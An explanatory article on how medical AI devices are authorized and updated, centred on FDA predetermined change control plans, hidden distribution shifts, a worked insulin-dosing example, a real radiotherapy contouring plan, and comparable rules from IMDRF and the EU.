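# Pre-approved updates to medical AI, and how to detect changes that cannot be seen from outside

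## How medical AI is approved and what can change afterwards

Medical AI is software that uses machine learning to help detect, diagnose, predict or treat disease. Some programs mark suspicious areas on scans, and others warn of infections or calculate drug doses. Before selling such software for use on patients, a company usually needs authorization from a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States. The regulator judges one version of the product on evidence from one set of cases. Afterwards, the company releases new versions, hospitals connect the software to more of their systems, and patients, treatments and laboratory tests change.

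Regulators have begun to approve some of these changes in advance through predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A PCCP, which regulators authorize together with the device, lists future changes the maker may carry out without a new submission and the tests each change must pass. It covers only changes that somebody foresaw. Someone has to notice any other change after it happens, and some changes produce few visible signs.

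### Devices and intended use

US law counts a product as a medical device if the people responsible for it intend it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. Software can qualify without any hardware. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for an advisory committee, lists software that analyses one patient's data and recommends a diagnosis or a treatment as a device, but not software that only handles a hospital's administration or encourages healthy habits. Some low-risk software, such as health reminders for people with chronic disease, may meet the definition, but FDA does not enforce its device requirements for such software.

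Much therefore depends on a device's intended use, meaning the medical purpose, patients, users and setting for which FDA authorizes it. Regulators determine the intended use from the device's label, advertising and design, and from how the company distributes it. A device does not acquire a new intended use solely because the company knows that doctors are using it for something else. The way hospitals use a device can therefore change without changing its official intended use.

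Generative AI, which produces new text or images, makes the boundary harder to maintain. FDA's example is a program that summarizes a conversation between doctor and patient. If the program invents a diagnosis that neither of them raised, it is diagnosing. Many such products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company often supplies. The foundation model generally has no medical intended use, but a product that a manufacturer builds on it may have one, in which case FDA regulates the product.

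### Routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and exempts most of the lowest-risk ones from review before sale. The rest go through one of three review routes.

- **510(k) clearance** is for devices of low to moderate risk that resemble one already on the market, the "predicate". The maker has to show that the new device is substantially equivalent: it has the same intended use, and any technical differences do not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.
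- **De Novo classification** is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. A successful request creates a new device type, with its own rules, and later products can then use the 510(k) route.
- **Premarket approval** (PMA) is for high-risk devices. The maker has to supply evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and comparison with a predicate does not suffice.

Almost all medical AI reaches the market through FDA's 510(k) pathway. The software company IntuitionLabs counted 1,553 510(k) entries in FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, or 96.2%, compared with 40 De Novo and 21 PMA entries. Clearance is seldom based on evidence that a device improves patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that FDA had authorized by December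 5, 2025. The search found registered prospective trials for 34 devices and evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission for three. For most devices, then, accuracy on a set of test cases is the only baseline for measuring a later decline.

The maker of a cleared device must submit a new 510(k) before changing it in a way that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or making a major change in its intended use. The maker decides whether a change requires a submission. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) advises companies to consider a change's unintended effects as well as its intended ones, since even an operating-system upgrade can disrupt other parts of a device. A change meant to significantly improve clinical results will probably also need a new submission. For smaller changes, the company tests and documents the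 new version and keeps the records for inspectors. FDA's *PMA supplements* rule similarly requires makers of high-risk devices, in general, to obtain approval of a supplement before making any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

Companies that update software every few weeks find this slow. One of them, the Australian radiology software maker Harrison.ai, asked FDA to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review where the manufacturer already had a related device on the market. In return, manufacturers would monitor their products after release, publish information about them and train users. FDA refused in a final order of September 17, 2026 (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*). It found that neither the company nor the public comments had shown that review before sale was unnecessary. Monitoring after release still only supplements that review.

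### Locked models, learning models and an example

A locked model always gives the same output for the same input, and use does not change it. A continually learning, or unlocked, model takes in new data after release through a defined process, so its output for the same input may change. By November 2024, the FDA had not authorized any unlocked AI devices. The updates it had handled until then replaced one locked version with another.

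The distinction suits a program that maps an image to a score, but it suits newer systems less well. A generative model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. A system's behaviour can also change without further training, because it also depends on the instructions, tools, permissions and stored information around the model.

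Later sections also use the following hypothetical example. Suppose a company sells an assistant that advises hospital doctors on insulin doses for adults with diabetes. The assistant runs on another company's foundation model. It reads glucose measurements, meals and earlier doses, and displays a suggested dose with a short explanation. The doctor then decides what dose to give. Over the following year, the hospital and the company extend the assistant.

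| | At authorization | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (how far it acts without a person deciding) | Suggests a dose | Places routine insulin orders itself |
| Access (what it can read and act on) | Reads the patient's record | Also writes to the record |
| Learned context (what it gathers in use and reuses) | Keeps nothing between sessions | Stores notes on patients and clinicians |
| Model weights | Original version | Original version |

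The weights stay the same, but each of the other three changes alters the risk. When the assistant only suggested doses, a doctor could catch a tenfold error before it reached the patient. Once it places orders, the next person to check may be a nurse or a pharmacist. Write access means that its mistakes can spread to other staff and programs that rely on the record. The stored notes also affect later advice. A note that a patient skips lunch on dialysis days may improve the assistant's suggestions for that patient, but a note that a doctor rejects large doses may lead it to suggest smaller ones to that doctor, whatever the patient needs. Testing the model by itself, on the original cases and with no stored notes, would give the same results as before.

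Devices similar to the assistant as first sold already exist. FDA (2018) created a device type called the "insulin therapy adjustment device", in the moderate-risk class II, after a De Novo request from the company DreaMed Diabetes. Later devices of the type could then use the 510(k) route (Mulero, 2018, *CDRH Issues Final Orders on Medical Devices for Insulin Adjustment, Drug Screening*). These devices recommend adjustments to insulin therapy. Software that controls insulin delivery itself belongs to another type, which the agency created in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (FDA, 2022). FDA (2025) cleared the algorithm of the Omnipod 5 insulin pump under that second type. An assistant that writes an order for a nurse to carry out falls between the two types and does not fit neatly into either.

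The extended assistant is further from clinical use, though researchers are building systems with all its features. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provisionally included 557 studies of medical systems that plan, use tools, keep a memory or work through several steps. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small panels of experts. Rules are also at an early stage, with the FDA (2026) inviting comments on generative and agentic devices until October 19, 2026.

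### When the patients change

A device can also go wrong when nothing in it has changed, including its notes and permissions, because the cases it is used on have changed. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the cases or outcomes on which a system was tested and those on which it is now used. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses "dataset shift" more narrowly, for a mismatch that makes a system perform worse. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* gives clinical examples. In one, Norgeot and colleagues built a model at a university hospital to predict how rheumatoid arthritis would develop. On a standard measure of discrimination, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.91 there and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients.

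Two letters make the idea more exact. Let *X* stand for what the system receives about a patient, such as an image or a set of measurements, and *Y* for the true answer, such as the diagnosis. *P(X)* is then how often each kind of input arrives. *P(Y|X)* is how likely each answer is once the input is known. Together they describe everything the system meets, because

*P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)*,

and a shift has to alter at least one of the two factors.

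**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, while the relation between inputs and correct answers, *P(Y|X)*, stays the same. In a study described in the supplement, Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial melanoma detector on photographs of the same skin lesions before and after someone had marked the skin with a surgical pen. The ink doesn't affect whether a lesion is cancerous, but the detector's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly identifies as harmless, differed by up to 40% depending on the marking. Covariate shift causes this kind of error when a model has learned the relation between input and answer well only for the kinds of input that were common in its training data.

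**Concept shift** is a change in *P(Y|X)*, the probability of an outcome given an input. Pate and colleagues, also in the supplement, found that a model of cardiovascular risk became miscalibrated over time (its predicted risks no longer matched the rate of disease). The most likely reason was the spread of statins, which lower cholesterol. In a hypothetical example, 10% of people with a certain profile used to have a heart attack, and better treatment cuts this to 7%. The model still predicts 10%, because neither it nor the profile has changed.

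Real events usually combine these kinds of shift. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a program that warned staff of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses had been reporting too many alerts from the program, which was made by the records company Epic Systems. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, described the alerts as spurious. They attributed them to a change in the patients, which had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. In the terms above, this was both a covariate shift and a concept shift.

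*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) supports the nurses' account but does not establish the cause. It compared the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it. The number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363, so the share of patients setting off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations and sent healthier patients home, which would raise the share of patients with alerts but not the number of alerts. The 410 extra alerts a day probably came from sicker patients, from patients whose COVID-19 fevers the program misread, or from both.

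To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a label for each patient, the true answer against which to score the alert. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They added that even correct alerts might have been of little use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

### Changes that do not show

The sepsis program at least sounded alerts more often, which drew attention. A hidden shift is a change that matters for safety or performance but does not appear, or does not appear in time, in the inputs and outputs that an outside observer records. It can happen in three ways.

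*The outcomes change but the inputs do not.* The risk model and the statins are close to a pure case. Patients arrive with the same ages, smoking habits and blood pressure as before, and the model gives them the same scores. The evidence of error is that fewer of them have heart attacks than the model predicted, which takes years to measure. Until then, even a perfect log of inputs and outputs would not reveal the error.

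*The system changes inside.* The insulin assistant that has learned to suggest what a cautious doctor prefers still gives ordinary doses for ordinary glucose readings, but the reason behind them has changed. The consequences may appear only when that doctor treats a patient who needs an unusually large dose. Even in a fixed model, good results can hide a bad reason for a long time. Badgeley and colleagues, again in the supplement by Finlayson and colleagues, examined a program that detected hip fractures on X-rays and found that it depended heavily on the scanner's make and model and on the date of the order. When they compared images that matched on these points, its performance dropped significantly. The program had looked competent until then, and without this test the problem might first have appeared at a hospital that bought a new scanner.

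*A company that builds a medical device on a foundation model may not know when the supplier has retrained the model.* FDA compared this with ordinary off-the-shelf software, where the device maker gives up control over the software's life cycle "but still bears the responsibility" for the device's safe performance. The agency warned that device makers may find it hard to get detailed information about a foundation model's architecture, training methods and training data.

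Hospitals can also know about changes that others don't. Nestor and colleagues, whose study is among Finlayson and colleagues' examples, followed a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy fell suddenly when the hospital replaced its data-management program, CareVue, with MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements in a slightly different form. The hospital's computing staff could have given the date of the switch. After tracing the fault, the researchers changed how they prepared the data, and the model then worked with both programs.

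## How a pre-approved update plan works in the United States

If that intensive-care model had been an authorized device, its maker might have needed a new clearance before releasing the repaired version. With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that covered the repair, the maker could have run the agreed tests and, if the new version passed, released it without asking FDA again.

### From a proposal to a statute

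FDA proposed such plans in April 2019 in a discussion paper on software that uses machine learning. The paper drew on risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, and included 18 questions for the public. On December 29, 2022, Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to medical devices with or without AI.

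The statute sets the conditions, and FDA explains in guidance what it expects a plan to contain. It published a draft in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on December 4, 2024. The draft covered only machine learning devices, but the final version covers all AI-enabled devices. Baumhardt noted in *Small Change* (2025) that the two otherwise differ little on which changes qualify and what a plan must include.

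FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. The FDA Group, a consultancy, reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December 2024 text had taken its definitions of AI and machine learning from President Biden's 2023 executive order and cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The procedure seems to have stayed the same. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three parts of a plan and the three routes to market. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) describe a decision flowchart and example scenarios that the earlier version also had.

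A separate draft, FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), extends the idea beyond AI to products such as laboratory tests. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that FDA's device center made finalizing PCCP guidance one of its priorities for 2026, presumably referring to this draft, since the AI guidance was already final.

### What the statute allows

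Under Section 515C (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4), the maker of a device with premarket approval needs no supplement for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. Likewise, the maker of a device with 510(k) clearance needs no new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with a cleared plan.

In both cases, FDA may accept a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes. A company therefore cannot market an inadequate device by promising to improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Because substantial equivalence requires the same intended use, a plan cannot give a cleared device a new medical purpose. FDA may also require a plan to include performance requirements, new labelling and notification if the device does not work as intended.

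FDA also accepts plans through the De Novo route for new types of device, although the section does not mention that route. The agency expects to write any special requirements for these plans into the rules for the new device type.

FDA authorizes a plan only as part of a device's authorization. If it still finds fault with a plan after asking for revisions, the company can withdraw the plan and get the device authorized without it. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, companies had asked to add plans through the special 510(k), a shorter review for a company's changes to its own device, but FDA refused. FDA encourages companies to discuss a plan with its reviewers before submitting it. Ropes & Gray warned that such individual advice might be inconsistent, and doubted that updates would come out sooner given the work of preparing a plan.

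### The three parts of a plan

In the December 2024 text, FDA asks for a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For example, suppose the maker of the insulin assistant wants it to accept readings from another company's glucose sensor and to suggest better doses for patients on dialysis, who are already in the authorized population.

The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a test. For example, "Retrain the dosing model on additional records of adults on dialysis, so that its suggestions agree more closely with specialists' doses" specifies the part that will change, the patients and the aim, whereas "Improve the dosing model" would be too vague. The description also says how often updates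 are expected, which can range from once a year or less to continuous adaptation.

The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- *Data management* covers the collection of new cases and the method for establishing the correct answer in each. The maker has to keep test cases away from the development of the model, and should generally take them from different hospitals than the training cases. It should also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data as patients and treatments change.
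- *Retraining* covers the parts of the software that may change and the events that prompt retraining, such as reaching a certain number of new cases or observing a drift in the data.
- *Performance evaluation* fixes the study design, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, the thresholds that an updated version must meet before release. FDA asks for comparisons with both the original device and the latest version. It also wants the maker to check that an improvement in one respect, such as finding more disease, does not cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as raising more false alarms.
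- *Update procedures* cover the installation of the new version, the information for users and the monitoring of the device afterwards. FDA also asks whether the maker has a plan for restoring the previous version.

For the insulin assistant, the protocol might look like this. The details are hypothetical.

| Component | New glucose sensor | Better doses for dialysis patients |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Readings from both sensors, taken from the same patients at the same time | Records from ten hospitals, three of them reserved for testing |
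| Retraining | None | After 2,000 new patients |
| Performance evaluation | Doses based on the two sensors differ by no more than a set amount | Closer agreement with specialists' doses, with no more than a small loss for other patients |
| Update procedures | Add the sensor to the label and notify hospitals | Send hospitals the new test results and keep the old version ready |

If a new version fails and the maker cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and hold back the change. Baumhardt pointed out that the final guidance makes an exception, letting the maker test again if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, say, a corrupted file spoiled the test, but the maker investigates its own failure and has a commercial interest in finding a cause unrelated to the plan.

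The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and explains how the tests address them. It compares the unchanged device to versions with each change made separately, then considers all the changes together. For example, the new glucose sensor might read slightly high, but not by enough to matter on its own. If retraining has also made the assistant respond more strongly to small rises in glucose, the two changes together could produce excessive doses, which testing each change separately would miss.

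### Which changes qualify

A planned change has to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and the maker has to be able to test it. FDA gives three types that may qualify:

- better measured performance, for example from retraining on more data of the same kind;
- new sources of input, compatible equipment or limited changes to the inputs themselves, such as adding a patient's age or converting measurements into a standard form;
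- some changes in use, such as support for a particular group within the authorized patient population.

The repair to the intensive-care model would probably belong to the second type, since the researchers changed only how they prepared the measurements.

A pre-approved plan can seldom include changes to the indications for use, the official statement of which condition and patients a device is for. FDA considers it difficult to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe and effective after such a change. Companies pressed for more freedom, and Ropes & Gray described the final guidance as somewhat less strict on this point. The guidance allows exceptions, such as naming an additional device that the product may work with.

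A change that suits one device may be too risky for another, so FDA has no complete list of acceptable changes. It uses six hypothetical devices to illustrate what a plan can and cannot include.

| Device | Change inside its plan | Change outside its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
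| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera requirements | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound software | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |
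| Feeding-tube X-ray software | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Imaging system sold with a drug | Faster detection of lesions | New patients, or a different dose of the drug |

A change can perform well and still fall outside a plan. The collapsed-lung detector performs as well as the feeding-tube detector and learned from the same database of images, but it falls outside the plan because it serves a new purpose. The ventilator software's plan did list the change, but the maker could not carry out the agreed test and determined the correct answers another way, so the maker needs to file a new submission.

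### Automatic and local updates

A plan must also state how updates reach the device. In a manual update, a person performs or reviews at least one step, and so has a chance to stop a bad version before it reaches patients. In an automatic update, software makes the change without human review, and only the built-in tests and limits can stop a bad version. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go.

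Updates can be global, where every customer receives the same new version, or local, where the maker adapts the device to a particular hospital or patient. For local updates, the plan should specify the conditions that justify a different version. The label should describe the version in use at each site.

The ventilator software in FDA's examples has a local update, which the maker installs only at the hospitals concerned. Local versions may suit those hospitals' patients better, but they are harder to test because one hospital supplies fewer cases than many hospitals combined. They are also harder to monitor. If ten hospitals use ten different versions, the maker can infer little about the other nine from a fault at one, and has to check each version separately.

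### One device, two retrained models

FDA's example of an intensive-care monitor shows how a maker decides whether a change falls within its plan. The software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, stays within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. This margin is the largest loss of performance the test is designed to tolerate.

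In symbols, if *S*₀ is the sensitivity of the original device, *S*₁ that of the new version and *m* the margin, the new version passes when

*lower confidence limit of (S₁ − S₀) > −m*.

FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 3 percentage points. The retrained version detects 89%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.5 to +0.5 points. The version passes because the lower end of the interval is above −3. With fewer test patients, the same observed loss of one point might have an interval from −4 to +2, and the version would fail. Makers therefore have a reason to collect enough cases.

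The maker first checks whether the description of modifications lists the change, which it does. The maker then checks whether it has followed the modification protocol. It collected the data, retrained the model and tested it as agreed, and the test showed significantly fewer false alarms and acceptable sensitivity. The maker can now release the new version without a submission. It updates the label, informs users and files a record of the change.

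In FDA's other scenario, the maker retrains the model to improve its sensitivity. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same, but the maker notices that the model can now also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The description of modifications does not list such a claim, and the protocol has no method for testing predictions of a future state. The maker therefore has to assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA concludes that it could, so the maker needs a new submission.

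The example leaves open whether the maker could release this model without the new claim. If it did, alarms might sound before patients became unstable, even though the device's label and its two agreed measures would be the same as before. The maker knew about the new ability only because it looked beyond those measures.

### Labels, records and departures from the plan

The label of a device with a plan should tell users that the device uses machine learning and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. FDA recommends that the manufacturer add to the label, after an update, a description of the change, the device's current performance and the supporting data. The label should leave out planned changes that are not yet in the available version, since users might think the device already has them. A new version or model may need a new unique device identifier, the code that distinguishes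 it from other devices.

The plan has its own title and version number, which FDA cites in the letter authorizing the device. For each update, the maker must produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to FDA, but keeps it in its own records. If the maker later applies for a change outside the plan, it summarizes the updates so far. FDA uses the summary to understand the current device and does not intend to review again whether each update was adequate.

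Changing the plan generally requires a new submission, because a different test or a longer list of changes can affect safety as much as a change to the software. The maker submits the revised plan, preferably with the changes marked, and FDA concentrates on what is new. If well-established methods exist for evaluating the revision, the maker may be able to use the special 510(k), a shorter review that is not available for a first plan.

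A change that the plan does not mention falls under the ordinary rules, so a minor one may need no submission. If the maker carries out a listed change without following the agreed protocol, the change will likely need a new submission, because plans cover only changes that would generally have needed one without the plan. Deciding not to make a planned change is not a violation.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell, and FDA can seek to seize the product or obtain an injunction. This makes a plan more binding than the guidance that describes it, which contains only recommendations. But FDA usually does not see the test results before release, so it may not learn of a departure until an inspection, a complaint or the maker's next submission.

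### Why an updated version cannot serve as a predicate

Section 515C also limits the comparisons that companies can make in later 510(k) submissions. If a device has a plan, only the version that FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate. The U.S. Code gives no reason for this rule, but a likely one is that FDA has examined the evidence for the authorized version but not the test results for later versions.

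Suppose FDA clears a program that detects 90% of tumours, and a permitted update reduces this to 88%. A competitor must compare its program with the 90% version, so the small loss does not lower the standard for other products. A drawback of this rule is that competitors can still compare their programs with the 90% version if an update raises detection to 95%.

An updated version can become a predicate after the maker obtains a new 510(k) for a device that includes the updates. During that review, FDA considers the device's current performance but does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan. Other companies can then use the updated version as the standard of comparison for their own devices, even though FDA has seen only a summary of how the maker changed it.

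### A plan for radiotherapy software

A recent clearance shows an actual plan in more detail. On March 27, 2026, the FDA cleared a new version of Contour ProtégéAI+, made by MIM Software, a part of GE HealthCare (FDA, 2026). The program outlines organs on CT and MR scans so that doctors planning radiotherapy know which tissue to avoid. Trained staff review the outlines and correct them if necessary. The program is not intended to find or outline tumours or other lesions.

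The previous version, cleared in February 2025, had no plan. The new version's plan allows MIM to add models for more organs on CT and MR scans, and to create models for cone-beam CT scans from three Elekta radiotherapy systems. MIM may also retrain existing models with better data or a network design that FDA has already cleared. It may apply its existing CT models to the Elekta scans after retesting those models.

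This is a broad plan. Under FDA's guidance, a hypothetical X-ray program cleared only to check feeding tubes would need a new submission to detect collapsed lungs, because that is a new function. MIM can add whole organs to Contour ProtégéAI+ without one because the product is already cleared to outline structures in a variety of locations in the body. A company that obtains a broad authorized use therefore has more room for later changes. GE HealthCare (2026) said the plan would allow it "to iterate more quickly" and bring new models to customers.

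MIM has to test each organ separately. One test uses the Dice score, which measures how far the program's outline overlaps with the reference outline drawn by experts. If *A* and *B* are the two outlined regions,

*Dice = 2 × (size of the overlap) ÷ (size of A + size of B)*.

Two regions of 10 cubic centimetres each that overlap by 8 have a Dice score of 16 ÷ 20, or 0.8. For organs that the program has not outlined before, the score must exceed 0.8 if the organ is large, 0.65 if medium-sized and 0.5 if small. For organs already in the program, the threshold depends on its earlier published results. The average distance between the two boundaries must also be less than 3 millimetres. Finally, users rate the outlines from 1 (unusable) to 5 (usable as they are), and the average rating must be at least 3.

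An organ needs to pass only two of these three tests. In the version that FDA cleared, users gave an average rating of 2.6 to outlines of the optic chiasm, the small structure where the optic nerves cross. A rating of 2 means that an outline needs major edits, and a 3 means that it needs minor ones. The chiasm still qualified for inclusion because it passed the other two tests, in which MIM compared the new outlines with those from an older program.

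When MIM retrains a model or applies an existing one to the Elekta scans, the overlap and distance tests also require the new version to be statistically non-inferior to the most recently released model for the same organ. But an organ needs to pass only two tests, so it could fail the comparison on overlap and still qualify on distance and user ratings. The fixed thresholds are useful because if new versions were compared only with the latest release, the baseline would move with every update.

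Some checks apply to the model as a whole. MIM measures the total length of outline that a clinician would have to correct, which must meet a set criterion. It also examines results by age, sex, scanner, use of contrast dye and institution, and compares the outlines with clinical guidelines. When a new version is ready, MIM sends customers release notes describing the changes and any cautions, and each customer decides whether to install the update.

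These rules are more precise than a general promise to maintain performance, but their value also depends on the cases MIM tests on. MIM tested the cleared version on 189 scans from seven US institutions. Only 6.9% of the scans came from patients known to be between 20 and 40, and all the scans for the new brain model came from a single institution. MIM advises that outlines for younger patients may need closer review. If MIM tests future updates on a similar set of scans, they could pass every test with little evidence that they work well for younger patients or on brain scans from other hospitals.

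### How much the public can see

FDA's public database has a yes-or-no field that shows whether a 510(k) device has a plan. The entry for MR Contour DL, another GE HealthCare program for outlining organs, is "No". Hospitals and researchers have to read the public summary of a device's authorization to find out what its plan allows.

FDA recommends that these summaries include the planned changes, the test methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Companies may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. They may also provide the relevant information on request instead of publishing a 510(k) summary.

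MIM's summary follows most of these recommendations but leaves some details hidden from outsiders. It mentions "new CT models or MR models", but only the full plan lists the specific models and organs. The summary gives non-inferiority margins for the version that FDA cleared (a Dice loss of 0.1 and an increase in distance of 2 millimetres). It does not specify whether the same margins will apply to updates or how many scans MIM must use to test an update. A test with a wide margin is easier to pass, so a hospital that knows only that an update was "non-inferior" cannot tell how much worse the update might be.

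The case for confidentiality is strongest for the list of future models, which would reveal a company's development plans to competitors. FDA's reviewers see the full plan, and MIM says it will add the relevant test results to its user guides and white papers when it releases an update. Customers will therefore learn more about a particular change at release than they can from the summary beforehand. The case is weaker for margins and minimum sample sizes, because they reveal little about how a product works and a hospital needs them to judge whether an update has been seriously tested.

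## Pre-approved changes in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and elsewhere

MIM's plan for Contour ProtégéAI+ is valid only in the United States. To release the same update in Germany or Japan, the company has to follow local rules, which differ in who approves a change and whether anyone can approve it in advance. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a template meant to make such rules more similar.

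### The international template

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), known as N90, is advice to regulators and manufacturers. It creates no legal requirements and does not define which types of change are acceptable. It sets out five principles:

- *Focused and bounded.* A plan describes specific changes, all within the intended use of the original software.
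- *Risk-based.* The maker designs and carries out the plan as part of its ordinary risk management.
- *Evidence-based.* Evidence from the product's whole life has to show that its benefits still outweigh its risks.
- *Transparent.* Users know how the software performs before and after a change.
- *Total product lifecycle.* The maker keeps taking in new data and users' experience for as long as the product is in use.

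FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had issued a short statement with the same five headings in October 2023, and N90 lists it as a reference.

The three elements of a plan also resemble FDA's: a description of changes, a change plan and an impact assessment. The change plan corresponds to FDA's modification protocol but has no separate component for retraining, because N90 also covers conventional software that does not use machine learning. The acceptance criteria should be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful".

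IMDRF limits every planned change to the original intended use. Its example of a change that may qualify is retraining on newer data to cover more of an existing patient population. The maker of the insulin assistant could therefore plan an update that improves dosing for adults on dialysis, but not one that extends dosing to children. Because each change must stay within the original use, a company also cannot widen the use gradually by comparing each update only with the previous one.

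A plan is optional, and the maker can submit it with the device or later, with an application for a change. IMDRF suggests that companies worried about delaying a launch submit it later. As in the United States, revising an authorized plan will usually require a new authorization, though some regulators may allow minor revisions without one.

N90, which IMDRF assigned to its software working group, applies only to software. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, contrasted this with the US approach, under which a plan could also cover changes to hardware or manufacturing. For example, a new material for an insulin pump's tubing could go into a US plan but is outside N90. FDA also has one policy for AI software and another for all other devices, including software without AI. These policies overlap awkwardly with N90, as McCarty (2025) pointed out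 about the draft in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances*. A simple dose calculator falls under N90 and FDA's general draft guidance, but not under FDA's AI guidance.

Regulators decide for themselves whether to adopt IMDRF documents, and each may need at least a year to do so. A status report of September 1, 2026 lists the United States, the UK, Canada, Japan and South Korea as having only partly implemented IMDRF's 2014 risk categories for medical software, but fully implemented its 2025 principles of good machine learning practice (IMDRF, 2026). Principles are easier to adopt than categories that affect national law. N90 consists mostly of principles, but regulators can use it only if the law allows them to authorize changes that have not happened yet.

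### Planned changes under the EU's AI Act

The European Union already has such a law, but it does not yet apply to medical devices. The AI Act of 2024 classes an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment before sale. A notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state, carries out that assessment. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

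Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on the market, that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements. A change to the intended purpose, the European term for intended use, also counts. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider, usually the manufacturer, determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to be detailed and to explain the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

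This exemption expressly covers only systems that continue to learn, which the Act's preamble describes as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A maker who retrains a locked model twice a year must rely on the definition in Article 3 instead. That definition excludes planned changes, so the result is probably the same.

The EU AI Act is stricter than the United States about when a company can submit a plan for changes. Article 43(4) refers to changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment, while FDA and IMDRF both allow a company to add a plan when it applies for a later change. In Europe, a company that left the plan out at the start would probably need a new assessment to add one. The Act is less strict about content, since it does not require a test protocol with acceptance criteria for each change.

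### Approval of changes under European device law

Device makers must also comply with the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) or, for laboratory tests, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). Neither regulation exempts planned changes. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body that certified the design must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For other devices that need a notified body, the maker must report substantial changes to its quality system or product range, and any other changes specified in its contract with the notified body.

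Suppose the maker of the insulin assistant had described the retraining for dialysis patients in its technical documentation from the start. Once the AI Act applies, the retraining would not be a substantial modification, so the Act would not require a new review. But the retraining changes doses and could therefore affect patients' safety, so under the MDR the maker might still have to wait for its notified body to review it.

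"Significant change" is a separate term in device law that matters for older products. Devices certified under the rules that preceded the MDR may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if the maker does not significantly change their design or intended purpose. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the national authorities, a changed algorithm is a significant change, but a bug fix or security update generally is not. A company that retrains an older product may therefore lose the right to sell it until it has a full MDR certificate, even if it planned the retraining carefully.

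### Two reforms and the dates that now apply

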